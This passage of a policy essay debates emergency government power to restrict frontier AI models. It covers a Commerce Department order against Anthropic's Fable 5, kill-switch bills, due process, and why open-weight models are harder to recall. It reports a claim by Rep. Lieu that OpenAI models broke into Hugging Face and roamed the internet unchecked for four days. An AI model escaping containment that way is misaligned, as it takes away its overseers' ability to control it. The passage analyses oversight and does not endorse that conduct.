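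There is also evidence against a political motive. The Commerce Department lifted the order in under three weeks, and officials soon asked OpenAI to restrict its new model too. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the administration's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company it disliked. Even a well-founded order would raise that suspicion if officials kept their reasons secret.

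There is also a strong case for letting officials act quickly. A jailbreak is only text, so thousands of people could copy a successful one within hours, whereas a new drug has to be made and shipped. Attackers would learn from a 30-day public notice which model to try and how long they had. Representative Ted Lieu argues for a shutdown power in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), citing OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A House bill described in TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident.

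Lieu had also signed the June letter asking Lutnick for his evidence and criteria. The two positions are compatible, because the need for speed can justify acting without notice but does not explain why the department published no grounds afterwards or why the order had no end date. A few days before Anthropic received the letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

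Any such power would work much better on models hosted by the developer or its cloud partners than on models whose weights have been published. Anthropic could cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. That is far more complete compliance than the DEA ever gets from drug dealers. If a developer has published a model's weights, the government can order it to stop distributing them, but people who have downloaded a copy can keep using it.
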